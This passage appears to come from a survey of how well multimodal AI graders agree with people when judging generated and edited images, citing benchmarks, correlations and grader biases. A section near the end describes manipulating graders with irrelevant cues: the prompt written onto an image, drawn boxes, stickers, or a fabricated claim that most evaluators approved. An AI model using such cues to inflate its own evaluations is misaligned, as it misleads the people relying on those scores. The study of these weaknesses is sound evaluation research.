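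However, the annotators judged that about 83% of the cases met the requirement, so a judge that passed every case would have agreed with them 83% of the time. Gemini wrongly rejected 95 of roughly 992 correct cases (10%) and wrongly accepted 73 of roughly 208 faulty ones (35%). Wang and colleagues call it moderately conservative because it made more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances, but the 35% error rate on faulty cases matters more to someone who uses Gemini to catch faults.

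The team sorted the 168 disagreements by their main cause:

| Cause | Gemini too lenient | Gemini too strict | Share of all disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions at once, or logic | 20 | 28 | 28.6% |
| Positions, relations or actions | 19 | 22 | 24.4% |
| Borderline visual evidence | 16 | 20 | 21.4% |
| Text in the image | 8 | 14 | 13.1% |
| Subjective or vague requirement | 10 | 11 | 12.5% |

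About a third of the disagreements involve borderline evidence or vague requirements, where the majority verdict is debatable. More than half involve combinations of conditions, relations or actions, where there is more often a definite answer that one side got wrong.

GPT-5.6, a newer grader, did only slightly better than Gemini on the same cases. It agreed with people 87% of the time (κ = 0.56, compared with 0.53 for Gemini) and still accepted 68 of the faulty cases.

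Agreement can be lower when the judge has to decide whether a whole output is correct. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a language-model judge and people agreed on 66.5% of image outputs, but Scott's π, a measure similar to κ, was only 0.28.

### Ranking whole generators

Gemini's mistakes had little effect on the ranking of generators. Wang and colleagues ranked ten generators once by Gemini's verdicts and once by the annotators', and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96. The top three were the same, and the largest difference was for FLUX.2-dev, which was fourth in the human ranking and sixth in Gemini's. GPT-5.6's ranking also had a correlation of 0.96 with the human one.

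Liang and colleagues tested judges on single pairs and on a ranking of 16 generators. The last column shows how many places, on average, a generator's rank from the judge differs from its rank from people. A random ranking would be off by about 5.3 places.

| Judge | Quality | AUROC on pairs | Spearman's ρ for generators | Average difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Aesthetics | 0.51 | 0.05 | 5.25 |
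| HPSv2 | Aesthetics | 0.54 | 0.24 | 4.88 |
| HPSv3 | Aesthetics | 0.60 | 0.24 | 4.75 |
| Comparison with reference images | Aesthetics | 0.63 | 0.83 | 2.06 |
| FG-CLIP 2 | Prompt alignment | 0.63 | 0.58 | 2.81 |
| VQAScore | Prompt alignment | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.88 |
| Checklist | Prompt alignment | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.75 |
| Grader trained on expert reviews | Prompt alignment | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.25 |

The open model Qwen3.5 compares each image with reference images that experts have sorted into six grades. It starts in the middle of the scale and moves to better or worse references depending on the result. On single pairs of images, this method agrees with people only slightly more than HPSv3 does, but its ranking of generators is much closer to people's, probably because HPSv3's mistakes are more systematic.

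Liang and colleagues designed the reference method, the checklist and the trained grader, so an independent test might show a smaller advantage. VQAScore, which they did not design, also ranked the generators well on alignment. The preference-trained scores did poorly on aesthetics, but the team didn't test them on alignment.

### Results by judge and quality

Percentages, κ and ρ in this table are not comparable with each other.

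| Judge | Quality judged | Level of agreement | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Overall preference | Pairs of images | 51.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| PickScore | Overall preference | Pairs of images | 58.6% | Hu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Overall preference | Pairs of images | 60.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Overall preference | Pairs of images | 74.4% | Hu and colleagues |
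| Qwen3.5-397B | Overall preference | Pairs of images | 72.7% | Kan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Overall preference, five levels | Pairs of images | κ = 0.176 | Parthasarathy and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Anatomy, synthetic bodies | Single images | 51.6% | Parthasarathy and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One requirement of the prompt | Single images | 86%, κ = 0.53 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 | One requirement of the prompt | Single images | 87%, κ = 0.56 | Wang and colleagues |
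| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt alignment | Ten generators | ρ = 0.96 | Wang and colleagues |
| VQAScore | Prompt alignment | 16 generators | ρ = 0.87 | Liang and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Aesthetics | 16 generators | ρ = 0.24 | Liang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 with reference images | Aesthetics | 16 generators | ρ = 0.83 | Liang and colleagues |

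## Agreement with people on edited and subject-driven images

GPT-4o's grades for edited images match people's judgments much more closely than CLIP scores do. Still, published correlations between automated and human judgments of edits range from near zero to above 0.85. The studies asked people different questions, and some compared single edits while others compared whole editors.

### The same edits under all three judges

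Qu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *VINCIE*, trained an editor for sessions in which a user asks for one change after another. Their test set, MSE-Bench, has 100 sessions of five instructions each. GPT-4o receives the original image, the result of every step so far and all the instructions. It then marks the latest step from 0 to 10 for following the instruction and for leaving the rest of the picture alone. The team compared three automated judges with human judgments:

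| Judge | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| CLIP text score | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| CLIP image score | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The paper doesn't state the sample size, but its p-values are consistent with a sample of 100. At that size, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's Pearson correlation runs from about 0.32 to 0.62, and neither CLIP score's correlation is distinguishable from zero. Neither CLIP score measures both the requested change and what should stay the same.

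CLIP does somewhat better in *ADIEE*, which used the 179 editing tasks of ImagenHub, each attempted by eight editing models. The paper computed Spearman's ρ separately for each model and then averaged the results, so ranking the models correctly doesn't raise a judge's score. *ADIEE* also used AURORA-Bench, a set of 2,000 rated edits, many of them based on videos of people handling objects.

| Judge | ImagenHub | AURORA-Bench |
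|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| ADIEE's own scorer | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| CLIP directional score | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| CLIP text score | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| CLIP image score | 0.13 | |
| DINO similarity | 0.04 | |
| One person with another | 0.42 | |

The CLIP image score and DINO similarity usually compare each result with the source image. Here they compared it with a reference edit, so an untouched photograph no longer scored perfectly, but their correlations with human judgments were still very low.

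GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings, 0.38, is close to the 0.42 between two people, so it is about as useful as one more rater. A noise-free judge could reach √0.42, or about 0.65, so the human figure is not the upper bound that *ADIEE* calls it. *VIEScore*, which introduced this comparison, reported about 0.40 for GPT-4o across all its tasks and 0.45 between people. It concluded that its method matched people on generation but struggled with editing. "Struggled" seems too strong for GPT-4o, since people also agreed less with each other about edits.

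The prompt can change these figures a lot. Adding one graded example to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's correlation on ImagenHub from 0.38 to 0.34 but raised it on AURORA-Bench from 0.40 to 0.48, slightly above ADIEE's scorer. For the open model Qwen2.5-VL, an example raised the ImagenHub correlation from 0.19 to 0.35. An open model's low correlation may therefore be due to a prompt that doesn't suit it.

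ADIEE's scorer is LLaVA-NeXT-8B, an open model, trained on more than 100,000 examples without human ratings. The team derived most of the scores from simple rules. An unchanged source image gets 0 and a reference edit gets 1. In a chain of edits, an image that shows two of four requested changes gets 0.5, and so does one that shows all four plus an unrequested change. Before this training, the model's correlation on ImagenHub was 0.04.

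### Choosing between two edits

The same team tested the judges on pairs of edits. GenAI-Bench has 919 pairs and four possible answers: the first edit is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are bad. AURORA-Bench has 1,600 pairs and three possible answers, with a single option for ties.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench, four answers | AURORA-Bench, three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.9% | 33.4% |
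| CLIP image score | 39.0% | |
| CLIP text score | 39.4% | 42.9% |
| CLIP directional score | 43.1% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 50.8% |
| ADIEE's own scorer | 60.0% | 55.6% |

GPT-4o's accuracy is twice the chance level on GenAI-Bench and one and a half times the chance level on AURORA-Bench. It is lower than the 65% or 70% in studies with only two answers, where chance is higher. GPT-4o is also more consistent than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did slightly better on GenAI-Bench but worse than chance on AURORA-Bench.

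Some of the other results provide little evidence of how well a judge perceives images. Three open models, LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral, all scored exactly 26.12% on GenAI-Bench, which suggests that they gave the same answer for every pair. ADIEE's appendix also gives its AURORA-Bench score as 52.9% instead of the 55.6% reported elsewhere in the paper. The lower score would reduce its lead over GPT-4o from almost five points to two, which is within the margin of error for 1,600 pairs.

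### Ranking editors, and deciding whether an edit worked

Agreement with people is much higher when the scorer ranks editing models than when it rates single edits. ADIEE ranked ten models by their average scores, and this ranking had a Spearman's ρ of 0.89 with the one from GenAI-Arena, a public voting site. The scorer's correlation with human ratings of single edits in ImagenHub was only 0.35.

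CLIP scores can still rank two similar editors in the wrong order. The team used its scorer to train an improved version of the editor MagicBrush, then asked 56 people to compare the two versions. They preferred the new version in 42% of comparisons and the old one in 32%, with ties in the rest. GPT-4o's average mark also rose, from 4.02 to 4.36. But the directional score, the CLIP image score and DINO similarity all fell slightly, so anyone relying on those three would have kept the old version. Of the similarity scores, only the CLIP text score rose, and by less than 1%.

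GPT-4o can rank editors correctly and still pass far too many edits. Qu and colleagues had people and GPT-4o decide whether edits succeeded. These are the success rates after the first instruction:

| Editor | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| HQEdit | 17% | 48% |
| UltraEdit | 31% | 67% |
| OmniGen | 33% | 85% |
| OpenAI's GPT Image 1 | 87% | 97% |

People and GPT-4o ranked the four editors in the same order, but people passed a third of OmniGen's edits and GPT-4o passed most of them. OmniGen trails GPT Image 1 by 54 percentage points in the human results and by 12 in GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o makes a weak editor look nearly as good as a strong one. GPT-4o was also more lenient after five instructions. It gave GPT Image 1 a success rate of 64% and the other three editors 7% to 8%, compared with 49% and zero from people.

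A company choosing an image editor to license could use GPT-4o's ranking, but it shouldn't use the 85% to estimate how many of OmniGen's edits its customers would accept.

### Why one benchmark reports correlations above 0.85

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Omni IIE Bench* that every metric they checked, including CLIP, had a correlation above 0.85 with human judgments. The figure near zero in *VINCIE* is not directly comparable, because the two studies measured different things.

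The high correlations are between rankings of eight editors by their average scores. Four annotators, two doctoral students and two professional designers, scored samples of 100 single edits and 20 longer sessions. Eight editors is also a small sample, so a correlation of exactly 0.85 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.97.

The question people answered also suited CLIP. They rated how similar each edit was to the benchmark's reference result, made by Google's editor Nano Banana, and the CLIP image score measured similarity to the same reference. High agreement therefore shows that CLIP can estimate how closely an editor's results resemble Nano Banana's on average, but not that it can tell whether an edit followed the instruction.

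For instruction following, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o instead. It wrote one to three questions about each instruction, with the correct answers, then checked the edited image against them. An edit failed if any answer was wrong. Only 7% of single edits by the editing model MGIE passed, because it returned most photographs almost unchanged. Its CLIP similarity to the reference images was still 0.86, which ranked it fifth of eight models, ahead of three that followed instructions more often.

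### Why another reports a GPT-4 grader near zero

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs*, had 20 experts rate 5,120 edits by ten editors. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4's scores and the experts' ratings was 0.22 for following the instruction, 0.08 for content preservation, 0.01 for visual quality and 0.06 for the three combined.

These figures are weak evidence about GPT-4o. The paper identifies its grader only as GPT-4, citing OpenAI's 2023 technical report, and gives neither the version nor the grading prompt, so readers can't check whether the grader received both images or what the marks meant.

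The table of results also appears to contain errors. In the row for MS-SSIM, an older measure of image similarity, nine consecutive values change in equal steps of 0.0706 if the later ones are negative numbers missing their minus signs. A spreadsheet's automatic fill could produce this, but real correlations would not. CLIPScore's correlations for visual quality and preservation are identical to four decimal places. In GPT-4's row, Kendall's τ is larger than Spearman's ρ for three of the four scores, though it is normally smaller. Until the table is corrected, it shouldn't outweigh the results for GPT-4o in *VINCIE* and *ADIEE*.

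Gao and colleagues also trained a judge, EditProbe, which reached a correlation of 0.78 with people's combined ratings. It uses a small network to predict the rating from the internal features of a middle layer of the open model InternVL3, whereas most graders write their score as text. The choice of layer made little difference, since the researchers' table gives 0.780 for the middle layer and 0.777 for the final one. They credit that choice with raising the correlation from 0.73 to 0.78, but the 0.73 belongs to a version without the small network. Nearly all of EditProbe's advantage over GPT-4 therefore seems to come from training on this benchmark's human ratings, which GPT-4 did not have.

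### Newer judges on recent edits

The editing part of MMRB2 tests judges on 1,000 pairs of edits by recent models, including GPT-Image-1, FLUX Kontext and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Some tasks have two or three input images, and others involve text or require reasoning. Hu and colleagues filtered the pairs as they did for generated images.

| Judge | Accuracy on MMRB2's edited images |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64.6% |
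| GPT-4o | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% |
| GPT-5 | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.9% |
| Agreement among the annotators | 96.3% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are too close to separate with 1,000 pairs, but both are clearly better than GPT-4o. All seven models did better on these pairs than on MMRB2's generated images, by 0.5 to 5.5 points. This is evidence against the idea that multimodal graders are generally worse at edits, but it doesn't prove that edits are easier to judge, because the two sets contain different pairs.

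EditReward, the counterpart of PickScore and HPSv3 for edits, is an open vision-language model trained on more than 200,000 expert choices between edits. It agreed with people on 67.2% of the MMRB2 pairs with a single input image. That is about as good as Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger general model, although that model's 67.3% also includes tasks with several input images. EditReward is a reasonable substitute for GPT-4o for a team that needs to score millions of edits on its own hardware, but GPT-5 is the better choice for a few thousand edits.

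In most of these tests, graders choose which edit is better overall. The results don't show whether a grader chose correctly because the edit followed the instruction, looked better or preserved more of the original.

### Whether the rest of the picture stayed the same

PVC-Judge, released with GEditBench v2, compares two edits only on how well they preserve what the instruction did not cover. Jiang and colleagues made it from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, using about 128,000 pairs of edits that they labelled automatically.

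For most edits to part of a picture, the labelling works as follows:

1. Seven editors carry out the same instruction.
2. A language model names the thing to be edited, and a vision model locates it.
3. Outside that region, several similarity measures compare the edit with the source.
4. Inside it, the measures depend on the task. If the instruction changes a car's colour, one measure compares only lightness, so a new colour costs nothing but a new shape does. For people, separate measures cover the face, hair and body, and leave out whichever of these the instruction changes.
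5. A pair becomes training data only if one edit scores near the top and the other near the bottom, the better one is not worse in either region, and the remaining measures support the choice.

An edit that changes the whole picture, such as a new style, leaves no untouched region to compare. Gemini 3 Pro chose the better edit in pairs of this kind.

Experts then compared 3,506 pairs of edits for a separate test. PVC-Judge agreed with them on 81.8% of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 76.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the test images came from the same seven editors as PVC-Judge's training data, so it had already learned from their typical faults. Nano Banana Pro was the only new editor. PVC-Judge's lead could be smaller on edits by unfamiliar models.

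The test also includes only pairs in which the better-preserved edit is at least as good in instruction following, visual quality and overall preference. An edit that preserves everything because it barely changes the picture is therefore never the right answer against a more successful edit. This makes the test easier for any judge that tends to choose the better edit overall.

Such edits do appear in the benchmark's ranking of 16 editors. GLM-Image came first for preservation and last for following instructions. GPT Image 1.5 was the reverse, first for following instructions and second to last for preservation. Jiang and colleagues compared their overall ranking with the public editing arena of Artificial Analysis and found a Spearman correlation of 0.93. The same calculation for each quality, using their published ratings, gives very different results:

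| Ranking of the 16 editors | Judge | Spearman's ρ with the arena |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.98 |
| Visual quality | GPT-4o | 0.69 |
| Preservation | PVC-Judge | 0.12 |
| All three combined | Both | 0.93 |

GPT-4o's ranking by instruction following predicts the voters' ranking better than its ranking by combined score does, and its ranking by preservation hardly predicts it. Arena voters may care mainly about whether the editor did what they asked, or they may not notice a slightly altered face or background. Preservation still matters for some uses. For example, an online shop that changes the background of a product photograph can't accept a different product, even if most voters would like the picture.

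GPT-4o's 0.98 also shows that an older grader can still rank editors well when it compares their results in pairs. But the editors here differ widely in strength, and the arena used different test images. GPT-4o's 65.0% on MMRB2 is a better guide to how it would do on a single difficult pair.

Jiang and colleagues also found that a small grader, Qwen3-VL-8B, agreed with people significantly less often when it had to write its reasons before choosing an edit, while the order made little difference to Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers suggest that a long explanation draws the small model's attention away from the images. They therefore ask only for the choice, which took 134 seconds for 890 pairs, compared with 412 seconds when they asked for a choice and then an explanation.

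### Whether it is the same dog

A judge of subject-driven images has to ignore large changes in pose and setting but notice small differences in the subject itself. If the reference photographs show a dog asleep on a sofa, a picture of the same dog running on a beach should pass, and a picture of another dog asleep on that sofa should fail. Similarity scores that compare whole pictures tend to get such cases wrong.

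*DreamBench++* (2024) replaced these scores with GPT-4o. Its 150 reference images cover animals, people, objects and styles, with nine prompts for each. GPT-4o scores subject preservation and prompt following separately, and both scores agreed with people's ratings more closely than DINO and CLIP did. Agreement was weaker on subject preservation than on prompt following, possibly because a grader has words for a setting like "on a beach" but may have none for a particular dog's markings.

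*RefVNLI* (2025) trains a model specifically for this problem. It uses video frames of the same subject in different poses and lighting as examples of a match, and frames of different subjects as mismatches. The paper also alters small identifying details in some images so that the model learns to detect them. The model judges the prompt and the subject together, and it agreed with people more than 87% of the time on lesser-known subjects. These subjects are a useful test because a general model can't rely on having been trained on many pictures of them.

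Faces allow a more direct measurement. To label training pairs for pictures of a particular person, Jiang and colleagues used ArcFace, a face recognition model that turns the reference face and every face in the new picture into vectors. The score is the highest cosine between the reference and any of the new faces, so the person can move to another part of the picture without lowering the score. For objects, the team cut the object out of both pictures and compared the cut-outs with CLIP and DINO, which prevents a matching background from raising the score. Neither method was tested separately against human judgments, so both are better as a check alongside a grader than as a replacement for one.

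### Tasks that mix editing and generation

Many real requests don't fit one category, such as a request for a poster based on a product photograph, a logo and a sketch. *ImagenWorld* (2026) covers such requests with six tasks that involve generating or editing images with no references, one or several. The subjects include photographs, artworks, screenshots and information graphics. People scored images from 14 models and marked the objects and regions that were wrong, producing about 20,000 annotations.

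The best multimodal graders agreed with people on which of two images was better up to 79% of the time. They were worse at identifying what was wrong. A grader might correctly prefer one chart to another but miss the mislabelled axis in the worse one, which a designer would need to find to fix the chart.

### Which judge to use for each quality

A recent multimodal grader such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro is the best choice for judging whether an edit follows its instruction, preferably by comparing two edits at a time. The direct evidence for these models is about people's overall preference, but the arena rankings suggest that this preference depends heavily on instruction following. GPT-4o is adequate for ranking editors of clearly different strength. No CLIP score is reliable enough to decide whether a particular edit succeeded.

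PVC-Judge has the strongest evidence for judging content preservation, at least for editors like those that produced its training data. A team should count its verdict only for edits that have already passed a check for instruction following. Otherwise, the team will reward editors that leave the image unchanged. When the instruction affects one small area, comparing the pixels outside that area is an additional check that takes little compute.

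The evidence favours judging identity with a model trained to recognise the same subject under different conditions, such as the one from *RefVNLI*, and adding a face recognition score for pictures of people. A general grader is good enough to reject the wrong breed of dog, but if the picture has to show one particular dog, someone who knows that dog should check it.

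## Errors and biases of multimodal graders

A multimodal grader can miss a real fault, such as a shadow that falls toward the lamp, or react to something irrelevant, such as which image came first. Its rate of agreement with people doesn't show which of these errors it made. Researchers separate them by changing one thing about an image or how it is presented, then checking whether the change affects the grade as it should.

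### Faults that graders miss

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, built a test set called FOCUS. For its image half, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image generated good images from 750 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote instructions for damaging them, and Gemini 3 Pro Image carried these out. Human reviewers checked every result. FOCUS has more than 4,000 altered outputs, but many are written answers about images, and 992 of the alterations are deliberately harmless. It has 1,844 damaged images, with four types of error:

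- visual fidelity, such as a wrong object, colour or number
- scene coherence, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon
- physical plausibility, such as a shadow pointing toward the light
- text rendering, such as "COEFEE" on a shop sign

Four graders judged the images in several formats. The table gives the share of damaged images that each one missed:

| Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
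|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, simple prompt | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| Single image, a mark for each criterion | 33.0% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| Score with the original as reference | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| Comparison with the original, simple prompt | 31.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| Comparison with the original, by criterion | 17.7% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.9% |

A miss means something different in each format. For single scores, it means the damaged image got the same score as the original. In a comparison, it means the grader didn't choose only the original. With a reference, only a perfect score for the damaged image counts as a miss, which is a lenient standard.

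Graders miss the fewest faults when they compare two images criterion by criterion, probably because the images are nearly identical apart from the damage, which makes it stand out. When a grader scores the images separately, a small fault may not change a whole-number mark. In real use, two candidates differ in many other ways, which would make a single fault harder to spot than it is in FOCUS.

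Averaged over the four graders, errors of physical plausibility were the hardest to detect, both with single scores and in comparisons, and errors of scene coherence were the easiest. A physical error such as a misplaced shadow can look normal until one works out where the light is. The difficulty with physical errors fits GPT-4o's near-chance accuracy on impossible body positions. Graders with a reference image had particular difficulty detecting text errors.

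The harmless changes make the miss rates harder to interpret. With the simple single-score prompt, Gemini changed its score for 54% of the damaged images, but also for 45% of the harmlessly altered ones. Any change in score counts as a detection, even an increase, so some detections may be noise. In comparisons by criterion, Gemini chose the original over the damaged copy 82% of the time, and over the harmlessly altered copy 86% of the time if the paper measured both kinds of pairs in the same way. Its low miss rate in these comparisons may therefore largely reflect a preference for the original over any edited copy, perhaps because editing leaves visible traces.

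Using Gemini models to make the test may also have helped Gemini as a grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro devised the damage, and it may be better at recognising the kinds of error it can come up with. But a preference for Google's image style wouldn't help it choose between the two versions, because the same generator made both.

How a grader treats small faults can also decide which system ranks first. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) had two graders score the same scientific diagrams. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked one version of a system called PaperBanana first, with 56.5 points, and GPT-6 Astra ranked it last, with 18.3. The diagrams often had disconnected or dangling arrows, which GPT-6 Astra penalised heavily and Gemini overlooked. An arrow that leads nowhere can make a diagram wrong, so the stricter grader is the better choice for this task.

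### More reasoning, and faults that don't lower the score

Khan and colleagues ran their main tests at the highest reasoning setting available, then repeated the two best formats at lower settings. When grading single images, the models missed the fewest faults at a medium setting. For comparisons, more reasoning generally made the results worse. The researchers could not tell why, because the models' reasoning was hidden. One possible explanation is that extra reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed in the image, and may instead produce arguments for a wrong first impression.

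A grader's explanation can also mention a fault that doesn't change the score. Khan and colleagues used a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the Gemini grader's explanations for any mention of an error. Counting these mentions as detections reduced the misses only slightly, though more for single scores than for comparisons. A coarse scale could explain why a score stays the same. If the original gets 4 out of 5 because of a cluttered background, the damaged copy may also get a 4 even though the explanation mentions its misspelled sign. Some mentions may also refer to errors other than the one the researchers introduced, since Gemini 2.5 Flash checked for any error.

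### Text, boxes and borders

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested irrelevant cues on 500 generated images, a set they call FRAME. People scored how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 to 5. Eight graders then scored the images from 0 to 5, before and after the researchers added text, boxes or black borders, or changed the brightness. GPT-4o's average scores rose most with the prompt written on the image or with boxes drawn around objects:

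| Images | Unchanged | Prompt written on the image | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.70 |
| Animals | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Illustrations | 1.09 | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| Indoor scenes | 1.14 | 1.64 | 2.05 |

The paper concludes that every grader is vulnerable. The best evidence is the written prompt, which raised the average score from all eight graders in all five categories of image. GPT-4.1's averages rose by only 0.07 to 0.12 points, while the average from LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, rose from 1.11 to 2.30 on indoor scenes.

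The paper's percentages make some effects look larger than they are. GPT-4o's 78% increase for animals with boxes is a rise of about half a point on a five-point scale, from a very low baseline. GPT-4.1 mini's 11% increase for brighter animal pictures is a rise of 0.11 points.

The paper's "success rate" is also weak evidence. It is the share of cue-category combinations in which the average score rose at all, and it was 68% for GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-4o mini. A cue with no effect would raise the average about half the time by chance. The chance level is probably higher here, because Hwang and colleagues tried several settings for most cues and reported the most influential one. If a caption had no effect, the highest average from five positions would still beat the original five times out of six. The written prompt raised the average in all 40 combinations, which is much harder to explain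 by chance. If each combination independently had a five-in-six chance of a rise, the probability of all 40 rising would be about 1 in 1,500.

The boxes raised GPT-4o's average score for the indoor scenes, bringing it closer to the human average of 2.48, possibly by helping it find the objects. The higher scores are therefore not necessarily less accurate, though the paper doesn't report whether they matched people's scores more closely on individual images. The cues can still make a comparison unfair. When GPT-4.1 mini compared two sets of images from the same prompts, adding cues to one set made it the preferred set in four categories where it had not been before.

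*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* reports a better-controlled test of 13 cues on 1,196 edits. It points out that Hwang and colleagues did not verify that their changes were harmless, and it used separate models and human reviewers to check that its own changes to the image left the requested edit intact. It also measured each grader's random variation, which was sometimes large. When Gemini 3.5 graded the same edits again, its scores out of 10 changed by about 1.4 points on average, compared with 0.2 for Kimi K2.5.

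Irrelevant cues changed all five graders' marks by more than their own random variation. A made-up claim that most evaluators approved of the edit raised every grader's marks. A small sticker on the image changed Kimi's mark for following the instruction by about one point on average. The sticker also changed GPT-5.5's mark for preserving the original by nearly two points, but this may not be a bias, since the instruction didn't ask for a sticker and a lower mark would be reasonable.

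### Which image comes first

In the same test, swapping the order of two edits reversed up to 60.9% of a grader's choices. Repeating the question in the same order reversed only 1.0% to 10.5%, so random variation can't explain the difference.

Larger models sometimes have less position bias. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a grader with four billion parameters often picked the first-listed image and did barely better than random choice. An eight-billion-parameter model from the same family showed almost no position bias. The smaller grader's choices were more reliable when they stayed the same after the images were reordered.

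Asking a grader to compare two images in both orders and adding the log-odds removes a constant preference for one position. Suppose the grader's log-odds of choosing image A over image B are t + b when A comes first and t − b when A comes second, where t is its real preference and b is the advantage of coming first. The sum is 2t, so b cancels. If t is −0.4 and b is 1, the grader picks A in the first order (0.6) and B in the second (−1.4). Counting these choices as votes gives a tie, but adding the log-odds gives −0.8, which correctly shows that the grader prefers B.

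Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, use this sum in a method called Swap-Pair. They had the open model Qwen3-VL-8B choose the best of nine images per prompt in several ways, then checked the choices against human ratings. In the table, 100% would mean always choosing the image that people rated highest:

| Method | Requests needed for eight images | Share of the possible improvement |
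|---|---|---|
| All images in one request | 1 | 27.6% |
| Each image scored alone | 8 | 31.0% |
| Each pair in one order | 28 | 30.7% |
| Each pair in both orders, counting votes | 56 | 35.1% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 38.0% |

Comparing each pair in only one order was no better than scoring the images separately, which takes far fewer requests. Some of Swap-Pair's lead over vote counting may come from its rules for resolving cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Swap-Pair needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, while counting votes in both orders works with any model.

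When a grader is shown all the candidates at once, a weak candidate can also change which strong one it picks. Chang and colleagues tested this by adding an image that the grader had itself judged worse than the two leading candidates. They tried 50 different worse images with each set, then 50 near-identical copies of a single one. On five open graders, the different images changed the winner in 22 to 31 percentage points more sets than the copies did. *EditAgent* found that putting all the candidates in one request helped it pick usable edits, but the choice between two good edits may depend on which bad ones are shown with them.

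### Grading without using the picture

A grader may also ignore part of its input. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models mark written answers to questions about images, from 1 to 10. They then removed or replaced the image or the question, which should have lowered the marks. Their measure is the drop as a share of the largest possible drop:

(old mark − new mark) / (old mark − 1), or 0 if the mark rises

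A drop from 9 to 7 gives 0.25, and a drop from 9 to 1 gives 1. The averages were:

| Grader | Image replaced by a black one | Image replaced by an unrelated one | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Average of all models tested | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.1 gave many answers nearly the same marks with and without the picture, although Lee and colleagues had designed the questions to require it. Gemini 3 Pro's marks changed a lot when the picture was missing but much less when the question was missing. The models may have had no good way to mark an answer without a question, but letting them decline changed the results little. GPT-5 mini declined in 17% of cases, and its overall reliability score went from 0.61 to 0.60.

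These models graded text, using the picture as evidence, so the figures can't be applied directly to generated images. But the same bias would be serious there. A grader that relied mainly on the prompt would give similar marks to good and bad images, and one that ignored the prompt would reward attractive pictures of the wrong thing.

### Whether graders favour their own company's images

Language models tend to rate their own writing too highly. Koyama, Wada and colleagues measured this with image captions in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026). Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images and then scored all the captions. A model might give its own captions high scores because they are good, so the researchers adjusted for how high each model's scores tended to be, then compared the scores it gave its own captions with those the other models gave them.

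All 12 models favoured their own captions. GPT-4o's self-preference score was 0.55, the second lowest, when it also received human-written reference captions. Without references, which is how graders usually judge generated images, its score was 1.08. InternVL2.5-8B, an open model, had the highest self-preference in both settings, at about 3. Self-preference is measured in standard deviations of the 12 models' adjusted scores for the same captions, so a high value can correspond to a small difference in raw marks if the other models mostly agreed.

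Self-preference in captions may not carry over to images. Koyama and colleagues suggest that a model favours text it assigns a high probability, which includes its own. An image grader and a generator from the same company are often different models, so this explanation may not apply to them.

A few studies have tested images directly, and most found little sign of favouritism. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these average marks:

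| Generator | Company | GPT-5's mark | Gemini's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 7.55 | 7.65 |
| GPT-Image-1 | OpenAI | 7.49 | 7.60 |
| Nano Banana | Google | 7.21 | 7.06 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 7.13 | 6.80 |

Gemini gave OpenAI's images higher marks than GPT-5 did and Google's images lower marks, the opposite of what favouritism would produce. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) found the same top three generators, one from OpenAI and two from Google, whether Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.4 did the grading. However, both graders used checklists written by Gemini, which may have made their results more alike.

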